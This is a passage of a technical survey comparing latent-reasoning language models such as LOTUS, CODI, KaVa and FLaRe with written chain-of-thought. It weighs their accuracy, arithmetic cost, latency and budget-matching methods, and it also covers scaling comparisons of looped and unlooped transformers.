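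To compare arithmetic, we have to estimate the number of position-passes. For the equation run, 150 positions over seven passes make 1,050, or 900 if we leave out the initial pass. The timings support counting all seven. When LOTUS ran with only six positions, its reasoning took 110.9 milliseconds, which is 15.8 per pass if it makes seven passes and 18.5 if it makes six. The seven-pass figure is closer to CODI's 14.7 milliseconds per pass.

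The paper doesn't give the length of the written chains, but Ouali and colleagues counted 24 sequential passes for written reasoning on GSM8K in a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same kind of equations. If the 3B model also writes 24 tokens, each takes 14.1 milliseconds, about as long as one of CODI's thoughts. At that speed, the sentence chains would be about 68 tokens long, close to the 70.1 tokens that Deng and colleagues reported for their written baseline.

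By these estimates, LOTUS does about 44 times as much arithmetic as the written chain with equations (1,050 position-passes against 24) and 31 times as much with sentences (2,100 against 68). The output head adds a little arithmetic for each written token, but far too little to close the gap. If the count includes a 100-token question, the ratio for equations drops from 44 to about nine.

No version of LOTUS trained on sentences comes close to the amount of arithmetic in the written chain, but another latent method, *KaVa* (Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues, 2025), does. KaVa fine-tunes the same Llama model to refine 24 latent positions together over three rounds. It trains the keys and values at those positions to match a shortened copy of a written solution's KV cache. The three rounds take 72 position-passes, or 96 with an initial pass.

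The table compares the latent models with written reasoning when one quantity is roughly equal. The accuracies and times are published figures, and the position-passes in brackets are our estimates.

| Solutions | Roughly equal | Latent model | Written reasoning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Accuracy | LOTUS: 70.0%, 133 ms | 71.5%, 339 ms | LOTUS is 2.5 times as fast |
| Equations | Positions | LOTUS with 30 positions: 67.5% (210) | 24 tokens: 71.5% (24) | Writing leads by 4.0 points |
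| Equations | Arithmetic | LOTUS with 6 positions: 49.7% (42) | 24 tokens: 71.5% (24) | Writing leads by 21.8 points |
| Equations | Six or seven passes | LOTUS: 70.0% (1,050) | No chain: 38.3%, standing in for six tokens | LOTUS probably leads |
| Equations | Six position-passes | CODI: 60.8% (6) | No chain: 38.3%, standing in for six tokens | CODI probably leads |
| Sentences | Accuracy | LOTUS: 68.1%, 141 ms | 68.4%, 964 ms | LOTUS is 6.8 times as fast |
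| Sentences | Arithmetic | KaVa: 60.0% (72 to 96) | 68.4% (about 68) | Writing leads by 8.4 points |
| Sentences | Six or seven passes | LOTUS: 68.1% (2,100) | No chain: 38.3%, standing in for six tokens | LOTUS probably leads |

### Elapsed time

For a single user, LOTUS is 2.5 times as fast as written reasoning during the reasoning phase, but 2.1 times as fast over the whole request, which takes 181 milliseconds with LOTUS and 384 with written reasoning. The advantage is smaller over the whole request because all the models also read the question and write a short answer, which takes about 45 to 50 milliseconds for both LOTUS and written reasoning.

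It is less certain that the two are equally accurate. The 1.5-point gap is about 20 questions and could be due to chance, since the random error from a test of this size is about 1.3 points for each model. But the written baseline may be weak. With the same Llama model and type of training data, Ouali and colleagues got 72.4% from written reasoning and Kuzina and colleagues got 73.2%. LOTUS trails these scores by 2.4 and 3.2 points.

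The choice of baseline also matters on other tests. Fan and colleagues report that LOTUS averages 63.9% on three further sets of arithmetic problems (GSM-Hard, MultiArith and SVAMP), compared with 62.1% for their written chain. The written chain that Ouali and colleagues trained averages 64.2% on the same three, slightly higher than LOTUS.

The time advantage also depends on how many requests the chip serves together. Under the simple memory model from the earlier TPU example, seven passes over 150 positions take as long as writing 24 tokens when the chip serves five or six requests at once. With more requests, the written chain would finish first. Fan and colleagues measured only one request at a time.

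One of their other speed comparisons probably reflects the software. They report that LOTUS reasons 1.2 times as fast as SIM-CoT, which scored 62.3% with latents generated one at a time. But their SIM-CoT model has adapters (small extra matrices from fine-tuning) that slow every phase. It takes 29.5 milliseconds to read the question, while CODI takes 16.5. If the adapters slow its reasoning in the same proportion, SIM-CoT would reason in about 91 milliseconds without them, less than the 133 that LOTUS takes.

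None of these figures include training. Fan and colleagues started LOTUS from a model they had already trained on written reasoning, then trained it for another 30 epochs with gradients running through every loop. Some of LOTUS's accuracy may come from this extra training.

### Arithmetic and width

The comparison at nearly equal arithmetic uses the narrowest version of LOTUS, which has one latent position per block. This version still does 1.75 times as much arithmetic as the written chain, but scores 21.8 points lower.

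The size of that gap probably reflects the training more than the loops. Each latent position is trained to predict one written token, so a model with one position per block learns only the first token of each step. In the examples Fan and colleagues print, every equation begins with the same pair of angle brackets, so the training target may contain almost no information about the calculation.

They also ran the version trained with 25 positions per block using just one position per block. It scored only 51.4%, even though it had been trained on the full steps. This test has a different flaw, since the model was never trained to work with so few positions. Measuring how well LOTUS does on a small budget would require a version designed for that budget.

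KaVa is better evidence because its designers chose 24 positions for their main results. With equations, it scores 65.7%, while Kuzina and colleagues' own written chain scores 73.2% with at most a third of the arithmetic. This supports the conclusion that written reasoning uses arithmetic more efficiently on these problems at the 3B scale, but it suggests the gap is closer to 8 points than to 22.

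Separate versions of LOTUS, each trained at its own width, show how accuracy changes as the budget grows.

| Latent positions | Position-passes, with seven passes | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 49.7% |
| 30 | 210 | 67.5% |
| 60 | 420 | 68.4% |
| 150 | 1,050 | 70.0% |
| 180 | 1,260 | 70.0% |

Most of the gain comes by 30 positions. Going from 30 to 150 takes five times as much arithmetic and adds 2.5 points, but it adds little time. When Fan and colleagues changed the width of a trained model, its reasoning took 120.3 milliseconds with 30 positions, 133.0 with 150 and 141.2 with 300. Someone who only measures time for one user would choose the wide version, while someone who pays for arithmetic might stop at 30 positions.

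With 30 positions, LOTUS can also store about as many vectors as the written chain. It scores four points lower, even though it runs each position through the layers seven times. Counting latent positions as tokens would therefore favour the written chain, while counting only text tokens would give LOTUS a total of zero before its answer.

### Sequential passes and small budgets

With only six passes, a written chain would have to stop after six tokens. Fan and colleagues didn't test this, so the table uses the score for answering directly. This seems a reasonable substitute, because an equation such as 16−3−4=9 takes about seven tokens, so the model couldn't finish it. A model trained to write only the most useful intermediate number might do better than 38.3%, but it would need to gain more than 30 points to match LOTUS.

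Comparing LOTUS with CODI doesn't require this guess. Both make six or seven passes, and LOTUS scores 9.2 points higher. But LOTUS does 175 times as much arithmetic and learns from every token of the written solution, while CODI's latent training signal comes from a single position. When Fan and colleagues trained the looped architecture with CODI's signal instead of their own, it scored 64.4%, which is 3.6 points above CODI. More than half of the lead therefore seems to come from LOTUS's training signal. The rest could come from the extra width or other differences between the two training runs.

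At a budget of six position-passes, CODI is probably the best choice, with a score of 60.8%, because LOTUS can't use all its loops within that budget. At 24 position-passes, written reasoning becomes possible and scores 71.5%. The ranking can therefore change with the budget even when the measure stays the same, so anyone claiming that one method is better at equal arithmetic should specify the amount of arithmetic.

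The comparison also depends on the type of problem. In Fan and colleagues' results, CODI averages 62.1% on the three other arithmetic tests, the same as the written chain, and uses a quarter as many position-passes. But in Kuzina and colleagues' results, the written chain scores 6.6 points higher than CODI on GSM-Hard and 5.6 points higher on SVAMP.

### The effect of wordy solutions

On the same questions, the speedup of LOTUS over the written chain grows from 2.5 to 6.8 times when the solutions are sentences instead of equations. This is because the written chain takes 2.8 times as long, while the reasoning time of LOTUS rises by 6%, from 133.0 to 140.8 milliseconds.

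Written reasoning is less accurate with the longer chain, scoring 68.4% with sentences and 71.5% with equations. The equation chain is also faster, so a developer who has both kinds of training data should compare LOTUS with that chain. The LOTUS model trained on sentences is only 2.4 times as fast as the equation chain and scores 3.4 points lower. The larger speedup over the sentence chain is relevant when the training solutions exist only as prose, or when users want to read an explanation, though LOTUS doesn't provide one.

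Latent methods also compare better on arithmetic when the written chains are wordier. KaVa needs at least three times as much arithmetic as the equation chain but only slightly more than the sentence chain. At 3B, the sentence chain still scores 8.4 points higher than KaVa. With Llama 3.2 1B, however, Kuzina and colleagues report 55.7% for KaVa and 53.2% for sentence chains. If that model's sentence chains are also about 70 tokens long, KaVa gets its higher score with nearly the same amount of arithmetic.

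That reversal comes mainly from the written baseline. When the training solutions change from equations to sentences, the 1B model's accuracy with written reasoning falls from 61.6% to 53.2%, while KaVa's falls only from 56.5% to 55.7%. Small models may find it hard to learn from long explanations, in which case a latent method that compresses them could have a real advantage. But written reasoning trained on equations is still more accurate than either method trained on sentences, so rewriting the training solutions as equations would help the small model more than moving its reasoning into latent vectors.

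### A second system, tested on code

*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) introduced LLoCoT, which also refines latent positions together but writes computer programs instead of solving word problems. LLoCoT runs Qwen3-1.7B twice over 64 positions. During training, a separate encoder compresses each written reasoning trace into 64 vectors, and LLoCoT learns to predict them.

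*Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (Tu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with written reasoning and with NF-CoT, the paper's own method. NF-CoT also uses 64 latent vectors, but it samples them one at a time, each conditioned on the question and the earlier vectors. It therefore comes close to matching the written chain on all three quantities at once, as the derivation predicts for sequential methods.

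| | Written reasoning | NF-CoT | LLoCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on four coding tests | 63.2% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Tokens or latent positions | about 81.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Sequential passes | 81.5 | 64 | 2 |
| Position-passes (our estimate) | 81.5 | 64 | 128 |
| Reasoning time | 2.47 s | 1.98 s | 0.06 s |
| Reported FLOPs (trillions) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

As with LOTUS, LLoCoT reasons about 40 times as fast as the written chain but does more arithmetic. Grau García and colleagues attribute the speed to parallel work, not to less computation. NF-CoT uses nearly the same number of position-passes as the written chain and is only slightly faster. LLoCoT's time saving on the whole request is modest, at 11.5 seconds compared with 15.2 for the written-reasoning model, because each model then writes about 400 tokens of code.

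The reported FLOPs may overstate the extra arithmetic. For the written-reasoning model, the figure equals two FLOPs per parameter multiplied by all 514 passes, including those for the answer. This counts the whole prompt as a single position. The same calculation gives about 1.8 trillion FLOPs for LLoCoT, but the reported figure is 2.8 trillion. The extra trillion may come from processing the prompt again on each loop. If so, the reported figures include the prompt for LLoCoT but leave out almost all of it for the written-reasoning model.

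Accuracy doesn't reverse here as it did for LOTUS. A simpler version of LLoCoT with a single loop scores 62.9% with 64 position-passes, fewer than the written chain needs. But a model fine-tuned to write code without reasoning scores 62.7%, half a point below written reasoning, and the uncertainty on each of the four tests is 0.6 to 1.1 points. Since reasoning adds so little on these tests, they can't show which form of it uses a fixed amount of computation better.

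NF-CoT's results also differ greatly between the two papers. With an 8B model, Tu and colleagues report an average of 80.0% on the same four tests, against 67.5% for standard fine-tuning on the same data. In the 1.7B comparison, NF-CoT scores below the model that doesn't reason. Model size may explain the discrepancy, but so could differences in how each group trained the baselines.

### A narrow latent model

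Latent models don't always need more arithmetic than written chains. FLaRe, built by Ouali and colleagues, has only eight latent slots and makes two passes per refinement step. The figures below are for Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K. The times run from the question to the end of the answer, for one question at a time on an Nvidia RTX 3090.

| Method | Sequential passes | Position-passes (our estimate) | Accuracy | Time |
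|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 24 | 24 | 59.3% | 267 ms |
| FLaRe, 1 step | 2 | 16 | 56.7% | 47 ms |
| FLaRe, 2 steps | 4 | 32 | 57.4% | 68 ms |
| FLaRe, 20 steps | 40 | 320 | 59.1% | 461 ms |

With one step, FLaRe uses fewer passes, less arithmetic and less time than the written chain, but scores 2.6 points lower. Its small latent block keeps P × R below T. With 20 steps, it nearly matches the chain's accuracy but no longer has an advantage in passes, arithmetic or time.

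FLaRe had more training data than the written baseline, including several solutions per question and a final stage on new questions. Ouali and colleagues also list a stronger written model of the same size, which scores 62.5% and would widen the one-step gap to 5.8 points. Their results still show that a latent model can save time and arithmetic if its designers keep the latent block narrow and accept a somewhat lower score.

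## Ways of bringing two models to the same budget

After choosing a measure of computation, researchers still have to decide how to make two models equal on it, and this decision can affect the result more than the choice of reasoning method. If a latent model uses more computation than the model it is compared with, they can stop it early or train a new version at the lower budget. If it uses less, they can give it more steps, or use the remaining budget to sample several answers and take a vote.

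LOTUS normally runs 150 latent positions through six loops. Fan and colleagues tried fewer positions and fewer loops, both in this trained model and in newly trained ones. Four of their results come from runs with between 420 and 450 position-passes, counting the initial pass.

| How LOTUS reaches the lower budget | Positions | Passes | Position-passes (our estimate) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
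| New model with fewer positions | 60 | 7 | 420 | 68.4% |
| Standard model cut to fewer positions | 60 | 7 | 420 | 64.2% |
| Standard model cut to two loops | 150 | 3 | 450 | 40.0% |
| New model with two loops | 150 | 3 | 450 | 14.6% |

The same base model scores 38.3% when it answers directly, so at this amount of arithmetic LOTUS is either 30 points better or 24 points worse. Removing positions saves very little time, while removing four of the seven passes should save more than half, so someone matching models on waiting time couldn't choose the best row.

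### Cutting a trained model or training a new one

Cutting needs no training and leaves the weights unchanged, so any change in the score comes from the budget. But the cut model runs under conditions it wasn't trained for. Retraining removes that handicap, so a retrained model should score at least as well as a cut one. This is mostly true when the number of positions is reduced. With 30 positions, the retrained model scores 67.5% and the cut one 59.4%. The cut model is slightly ahead only with six positions.

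For the number of loops, the result is the opposite.

| Loops | Model trained with this number | Six-loop model run with this number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 22.7% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 7 | – | 69.3% |

Fan and colleagues don't report the random variation in these figures, but three runs of the standard model had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The gaps at two, three and four loops are far too large to be due to chance, though chance could explain the gap at five loops and the small drop at seven.

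The models trained with two and three loops also score well below the 38.3% for answering directly. Such a model could learn to ignore its latent positions and answer directly, so a shortage of loops can't be the whole explanation. The training schedule probably contributes. Each stage of training hides one more written step, and the number of loops grows in proportion to the hidden steps. The six-loop model gets one loop per hidden step, while the two-loop model gets one for every three, so the two-loop model has less computation at every stage and may fall behind long before it reaches its full two loops.

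Neither column is therefore a reliable estimate of what two loops can do. Cutting the six-loop model to two loops and then fine-tuning it briefly might give a better estimate, since that model would start from 40.0% and have already been trained on the more generous schedule.

The choice between cutting and retraining also affects comparisons with other methods. PCCoT, like KaVa, refines 24 latent positions over three rounds, and Fan and colleagues cite a score of 54.7% for it on the same base model. With three loops, LOTUS equals PCCoT if we cut it and trails by 31.5 points if we retrain it. PCCoT performs best at roughly three rounds, whereas LOTUS keeps improving up to six, so matching them at three favours PCCoT even with the better procedure.

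### Giving the cheaper method more steps

A latent model that is faster but less accurate than written reasoning might catch up if it could use the time it saves. Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tested this for Coconut in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*. Their own method, Thinking States, generates short written thoughts while the model is still reading the question. On grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Thinking States scored 42.22%, Coconut scored 32.65%, and written reasoning, the baseline for measuring speedups, scored 60.50%. Because Coconut was slightly faster than Thinking States, the researchers trained further versions of it with more latent thoughts.

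| Latent thoughts | Accuracy | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32.65% | 3.14× |
| 9 | 33.48% | 2.53× |
| 12 | 31.29% | 2.08× |
| 15 | 32.35% | 1.77× |
| 21 | 32.65% | 1.38× |

The main text calls this a modest improvement, but the score rises only at nine thoughts, by 0.83 points. If the test set is the usual 1,319 questions, the random error on each score is about 1.3 points, so the figures are consistent with no effect. Each thought adds about 2.7% of the time that written reasoning takes, so Coconut would need about 31 thoughts to take as long as the written chain. Nothing in the table suggests that this many thoughts would close the 28-point gap.

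Li and colleagues took one CODI model, a Llama 3.2 1B trained with six thoughts, and ran it without retraining at every number of thoughts from zero to twelve. With six thoughts, it solved 690 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions. Of the 629 it missed, it solved 138 with at least one of the six smaller numbers of thoughts and 30 with at least one of the six larger numbers, including 13 that it solved both ways.

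These counts include only gains. Changing the number of thoughts can also make the model miss questions it got right with six, and accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of thoughts. CODI solved 845 questions (64.1%) in at least one setting, slightly more than the 62.3% solved with written reasoning. But that total counts a question as solved if any of thirteen attempts succeeds. To reach it in practice, a user would need to know in advance which setting works for each question.

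The model may also have solved some of the 138 rescued questions by reasoning in text, which it can still do when given fewer thoughts.

### A limit of the method or of its training

A flat curve could mean that latent thoughts have nothing more to contribute, or that training failed to make use of them. Training is the more likely explanation in the Coconut experiment, because every version scored below the 34.11% of a model that answers directly. The thoughts may have contributed nothing even at six, in which case adding more would not help. Coconut can do better than this with Llama 3.2 1B, for which Li and colleagues report 35.7%, against 27.8% for answering directly.

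Fan and colleagues cite SIM-CoT's explanation for Coconut's failure on larger models. As the number of thoughts grows, the latent vectors become more alike and lose their distinct meanings, until training collapses. This is a training problem, but that doesn't make it easy to fix. If nobody can train a method to use 20 thoughts, users can't benefit from them, even if the architecture allows that many.

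Extra capacity can also make the learning task harder. Ouali and colleagues trained early versions of FLaRe with 8, 16 and 32 latent slots. As the number of slots increased, the share of written solutions that a decoder could reproduce word for word from the latent code rose from 96.8% to 99.4%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.1% to 39.7% and then 25.4%. They explain that the model has to generate the whole code from the question alone, so preserving more detail gives it more to get right.

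Performance on the training questions would help distinguish between the explanations. In principle, a model with twelve thoughts can do whatever a model with six can, as long as it learns to pass its result through the extra ones unchanged. If it does worse on its training questions, optimisation has failed. If it does equally well on those but worse on new questions, it has probably overfitted. If the extra thoughts change neither score across several well-tuned training runs, it becomes more plausible that the method itself is limited.

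### Spending the surplus on a vote

The method that uses less computation can make several attempts, rather than one longer one, and return the most common answer. This requires some randomness so that the attempts can differ. Coconut and CODI produce the same thoughts each time they process a question, so only the answer's tokens can vary. FLaRe starts from random noise and can reach a different thought on each attempt.

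The number of CODI attempts that fit in the budget of one written chain depends on what we count. CODI uses six thoughts where a written chain uses about 24 tokens, which suggests four attempts. But each attempt also has to write an answer. In Li and colleagues' fuller count, CODI takes 15.2 tokens and written reasoning takes 34.0, so only two attempts fit, and a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two. If we instead match waiting time for a single user, many more attempts fit because they can run in parallel on an underused chip.

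The benefit also depends on how a model's errors are spread over the questions. Suppose it answers each question correctly with probability p, and that all its wrong attempts agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. Three attempts then give a correct majority with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.6, this is 64.8%, and with five attempts it rises to 68.3%. But a model that always solves the same 60% of questions and never solves the rest has the same average accuracy, and voting doesn't improve it. Average accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict how much voting would help.

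FLaRe can use extra computation for either refinement or voting. Using 20 refinement steps instead of one raised its accuracy by 2.4 points. The same computation could produce 20 thoughts with one refinement step each, or somewhat fewer once we count the answers. Voting among them would be the better use of the budget only if it raised accuracy by more than 2.4 points. Voting also works with written chains, so a comparison that allows it only for the latent method isn't matched.

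### Adaptive budgets

Some methods choose a different budget for each question, so there is no single number to match. Li and colleagues' Dynamic K-Head reads the question, then selects one, two, three, four, six or eight thoughts. They report the mean budget, which is the right figure for total arithmetic or a monthly bill. The maximum matters more for a guaranteed response time. If nine questions in a batch take two thoughts each and the tenth takes eight, the mean is 2.6, but the last question needs eight sequential passes before it can be answered. A fixed model would need three thoughts to roughly match the mean and eight to match the maximum.

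Compared with CODI at a fixed six thoughts, Dynamic K-Head improved both accuracy and mean cost in one of four settings.

| Base model and solutions | CODI | Dynamic K-Head |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, equations | 52.31%, 15.21 tokens | 54.44%, 12.03 tokens |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sentences | 46.70%, 15.22 tokens | 50.34%, 17.17 tokens |
| GPT-2, equations | 39.80%, 14.24 tokens | 37.68%, 11.56 tokens |
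| GPT-2, sentences | 37.38%, 14.26 tokens | 32.75%, 12.57 tokens |

Even in the favourable setting, much of the saving may not come from adapting to the question. The training loss includes a term that encourages similar budgets for questions of similar difficulty. When Li and colleagues increased this term's weight, the model chose almost the same budget for every question. It still scored 52.62% with 10.27 tokens, about the same accuracy as CODI with a third fewer tokens. A fixed-budget model that uses the same average computation and is trained on the same mixture of budgets would be a better baseline than CODI at six thoughts.

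### Curves and equal tuning

Plotting accuracy against budget is much less arbitrary than comparing models at a single matched point. In Amos and colleagues' experiment, Coconut looks like a weak method with a threefold speedup if only the six-thought result is reported, but both weak and slow if its running time is matched more closely to that of written reasoning. The curve shows that its accuracy barely depends on the budget, so using more than six thoughts isn't worthwhile. Readers can also use such curves to find the smallest budget that reaches the accuracy they need, and to see whether the more accurate of two methods changes with the budget.

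Each point on a curve still comes from one of the procedures above. LOTUS would have two quite different curves for loops, and a reader who saw only the curve from retrained models would conclude that the method is useless below four loops. A fair curve would show, at each budget, the score from whichever procedure did best on separate validation questions.

The best score also depends on how many settings researchers tried. Amos and colleagues ran Coconut with the default settings of its official code unless they noted otherwise. For Thinking States, they tested several chunk sizes and layers from which to read the thoughts, and accuracy differed by nearly 20 points between the worst layer and the best. In Li and colleagues' experiments, five weights for the difficulty term gave scores between 49.05% and 54.51%, a range more than twice the 2.12-point advantage over CODI.

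Equal tuning could mean the same number of trials or the same training computation, and the two differ when one method is slower to train. Amos and colleagues found that a training step for Coconut took about ten times as long with ten latent thoughts. Ten trials of a written chain could therefore use about as much computation as one trial of a long latent chain.

### What papers mean by "budget matching"

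"Budget matching" doesn't always refer to computation. In *TYLER*, Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a model that can interrupt its written reasoning to call one of three modules, each of which inserts four or eight latent tokens. In an appendix section called "Baselines and Budget Matching", they say that all baselines use the same model checkpoint, tokenizer, prompt and decoding settings whenever applicable, and explain how they chose each baseline's settings. These controls are sensible, but none equates the tokens, arithmetic or time the models use.

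Another appendix does include a claim about computation: for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the latent baselines' totals of written and latent tokens are within 10% of TYLER's. It doesn't explain how Lin and colleagues brought the totals this close, which matters because, as LOTUS shows, cutting and retraining can give very different scores. The claim also doesn't cover the baselines that reason only in text.

A 10% tolerance is wide for TYLER. On the larger Qwen3-4B, TYLER uses 628 tokens per question, so 10% is about 63 tokens. Training penalises a successful answer that makes more than five calls, and five calls insert at most 40 latent tokens. If totals are similar on the smaller model, two methods could count as matched even if one did no latent reasoning. Each latent token also takes more computation than a written one, because the model runs once to create it and again to read it.

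Lin and colleagues report token use and time separately for Qwen3-4B. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting used 1,050 tokens and 8.42 seconds per question, while TYLER used 628 tokens and 6.90 seconds, which is 40% fewer tokens but only 18% less time. The unequal budgets don't explain TYLER's higher accuracy, since it used less of both. The strongest baseline, which Lin and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to reason in text, was 0.32 seconds faster than TYLER and scored 3.13 points lower.

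A shared limit can also affect methods unequally. In TYLER's evaluation, every method could generate at most 2,048 tokens, and an answer counted only if the model put it in a box. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.16% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question. Guessing would give about 25%, so many responses probably ended without a valid answer, because of the limit or the format. This test accounts for three-quarters of TYLER's average gain of 9.22 points over chain-of-thought. The early-stopping rule that Sukthanker and Cameron used might have recovered some of the missing answers.

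### What a comparison should report

- The quantity that is equal, its value for each model, and whether it includes the question, the answer and any extra modules.
- How each model reached the budget, with the training schedule for every retrained version.
- What happens when a model reaches its limit, including whether it still gets to answer.
- The mean and maximum cost of an adaptive method, including any text it writes after its latent steps.
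- Accuracy at several budgets, with the variation between training runs and the score for answering directly.
- The number of sampled answers and the voting rule, with the same option open to both methods.
- The number of settings tried for each method, the training computation they took, and the data used to choose among them.

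## Looped and unlooped models matched by parameters, depth and training compute

Models that use continuous thoughts or pause tokens usually have the same network as the models they are compared with. A looped model stores fewer layers than it applies, so researchers also have to decide how large the unlooped model should be and how much data it should train on.

### Three baselines for a looped model

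Suppose a looped model stores eight layers of 50 million parameters each. It runs the first two and last two layers once and the middle four layers four times. It therefore has 400 million parameters but applies 20 layers to every token.

Training takes about three times as many FLOPs as a forward pass, because computing the gradients costs roughly twice as much as the pass itself. For D training tokens, and leaving out attention and the output head, the total is

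C = 6 × (N_once + R·N_rec) × D.

| What the unlooped baseline shares with the looped model | Parameters | Layers applied per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data | 400M | 8 | the same | 40% |
| Layer applications and data (iso-depth) | 1B | 20 | the same | 100% |
| Training compute | any size, here 400M | 8 | 2.5 times as many | 100% |

With equal parameters and data, the looped model does 2.5 times as much computation, so it can perform better for that reason alone. This comparison is useful when memory is limited, as on a phone with room for only 400 million parameters. In an iso-depth comparison, both models have the same depth and do the same amount of computation, but the looped model has fewer parameters. This tests whether repeated layers can replace distinct ones. Matching only training compute lets the unlooped model use that compute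 in whichever way works best, on more parameters or more data.

Saunshi and colleagues call the iso-depth baseline "iso-FLOP", but other papers use that term for any set of models with equal training compute.

### How much one recurrence is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of looped and unlooped models at equal depth. Each of their models applies 20 layers per token and runs its middle block once, twice, four or eight times. To keep the depth fixed, the block shrinks from 16 layers to eight, four and two as the number of loops grows. The models that loop two, four and eight times therefore have about 61%, 41% and 31% of the parameters of an unlooped model of the same width.

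They trained 116 models, 29 of each type, at six compute budgets from 4.64 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Within each budget they varied the width, and wider models trained on fewer tokens. They measured validation loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actual next token in text it hasn't seen. To put looped and ordinary models on one scale, they fitted the law

L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^−α + B·D^−β.

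E is the loss that more parameters or data cannot remove, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The recurrence-equivalence exponent φ measures how much the model gains from using the repeated parameters r times. A block looped four times would be equivalent to four distinct blocks if φ were 1, and the extra loops would add nothing if φ were 0.

The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. At that value, two loops are worth 1.38 distinct blocks, four are worth 1.89 and eight are worth 2.60. Schwethelm and colleagues summarise this as roughly half a block per recurrence, but the gain shrinks with each pass, from 0.38 of a block for the second to an average of about 0.18 for passes five to eight.

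At equal training compute, the best looped models had higher loss than the best ordinary ones at every budget.

| Loops | Extra loss (nats) | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03–0.06 | 3–6% |
| 4 | 0.05–0.08 | 5–8% |
| 8 | 0.09–0.12 | 9–13% |

A nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so we can convert a gap in loss into a gap in perplexity, and vice versa.

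The result seems robust within this type of model. Repeating the experiment with 18 and 24 layers and pooling all 240 runs gave an exponent of 0.47. In a pair of models trained with about 20 times the experiment's largest budget, the one with four loops still had a loss 0.061 nats higher than the other. The best learning rate was nearly the same for looped and ordinary models, so unequal tuning is an unlikely explanation.

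### A 410M model at the cost of a 1B model

Schwethelm and colleagues illustrate the exponent with a model like the one in the first table. An ordinary 20-layer model with 1 billion parameters has 50 million per layer. The four-loop version stores eight layers, or 400 million parameters. A small layer that feeds the question back in raises the total to about 410 million.

In terms of loss, the four layers used once count as four, and the four repeated layers count as 4 × 1.89, or about 7.6. The total of 11.6 layers corresponds to an ordinary model of about 580 million parameters. But the looped model applies 20 layers to each training token, so it takes as much compute to train as the 1-billion-parameter model.

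The 580M model reaches the same loss as the looped model when both train on the same number of tokens, and it uses 58% of the compute. With the looped model's full training budget, the 580M model could train on 1.7 times as many tokens and should reach a lower loss. The looped model also needs more arithmetic per token at inference, but it stores about 30% fewer parameters.

The memory saved by storing fewer weights matters little on a large server. In Schwethelm and colleagues' widest model, eight loops at a constant depth reduce the memory for the weights from 2.55 to 0.98 GB. But KV caches take up most of the memory, so an accelerator with 80 GB can then serve only 108 sequences of about 4,000 tokens at once, up from 105. On a small device that serves one user, the same saving could determine whether the model fits.

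### Training methods that change the exponent

The exponent depends on how researchers build and train the loop. Many looped models use truncated backpropagation, which sends gradients through only the last few loops. Schwethelm and colleagues skipped the earlier half of the loops, which saved about 30% of the training compute per token. They spent the saving on more data and got lower loss at the same budget, but φ fell from 0.45 to 0.38. (The starting value is 0.45 because these tests used only the four smaller budgets.)

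With φ = 0.38, the 410M model would match an ordinary model of about 540 million parameters instead of 580 million. By the paper's formula, training it would take as much compute as training a 730M model instead of a 1B one. Truncation therefore makes training more efficient but each loop less useful. It doesn't reduce the compute needed to run the finished model, which still runs every loop when it answers.

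Hyperconnections raised φ to 0.65. With them, the model carries two parallel hidden states from loop to loop and learns how to mix them. The 410M model would then match one with about 690 million parameters. With two loops, the looped models equalled or beat the unlooped ones at some budgets. But the unlooped models didn't have hyperconnections, which might have improved them too, so this comparison is less even than the earlier one.

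### Studies that fix the number of parameters

In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) studied how to use more compute in a model of fixed size. Their looped models repeat the middle third of their layers, with a mean of eight loops in the main experiments. The researchers first compared these with ordinary models that had the same number of parameters and the same training data. At 1.3 billion parameters, the looped model scored 28.44 on Core, a set of language tasks, and the ordinary one 25.45.

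The looped 770M model scored 25.07, close to the ordinary 1.3B model's score. Prairie and colleagues describe this as up to 87.5% of the quality of a model twice the size. That percentage is the share of the gap between the ordinary 770M and 1.3B models' scores that looping closes. Running a third of the layers eight times takes 3.3 times as many layer applications as the ordinary 770M model, so we estimate that the looped model does about twice as much arithmetic per token as the ordinary 1.3B model.

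They then kept both the parameters and the training compute fixed, which meant that a model with more loops trained on fewer tokens.

| Parameters | Training FLOPs (10¹⁸) | Best number of loops | Looped, Core | Unlooped, Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | 1 | 2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 140M | 2 | 2 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| 140M | 4 | 4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 140M | 8 | 6 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| 140M | 16 | 8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
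| 140M | 64 | 10 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370M | 32 | 4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 370M | 64 | 6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 370M | 128 | 6 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

Prairie and colleagues report that looping always gave lower loss and raised Core scores by 1.2 to 2.0 points. The gain in Core scores appears only at the larger budgets for each size, where the unlooped models had trained on a great deal of text. At 64 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the unlooped 140M model would have processed about 76 billion tokens, or more than 500 per parameter. A common rule of thumb for the best use of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter. More data helps such a small model very little, so additional loops become a better use of compute.

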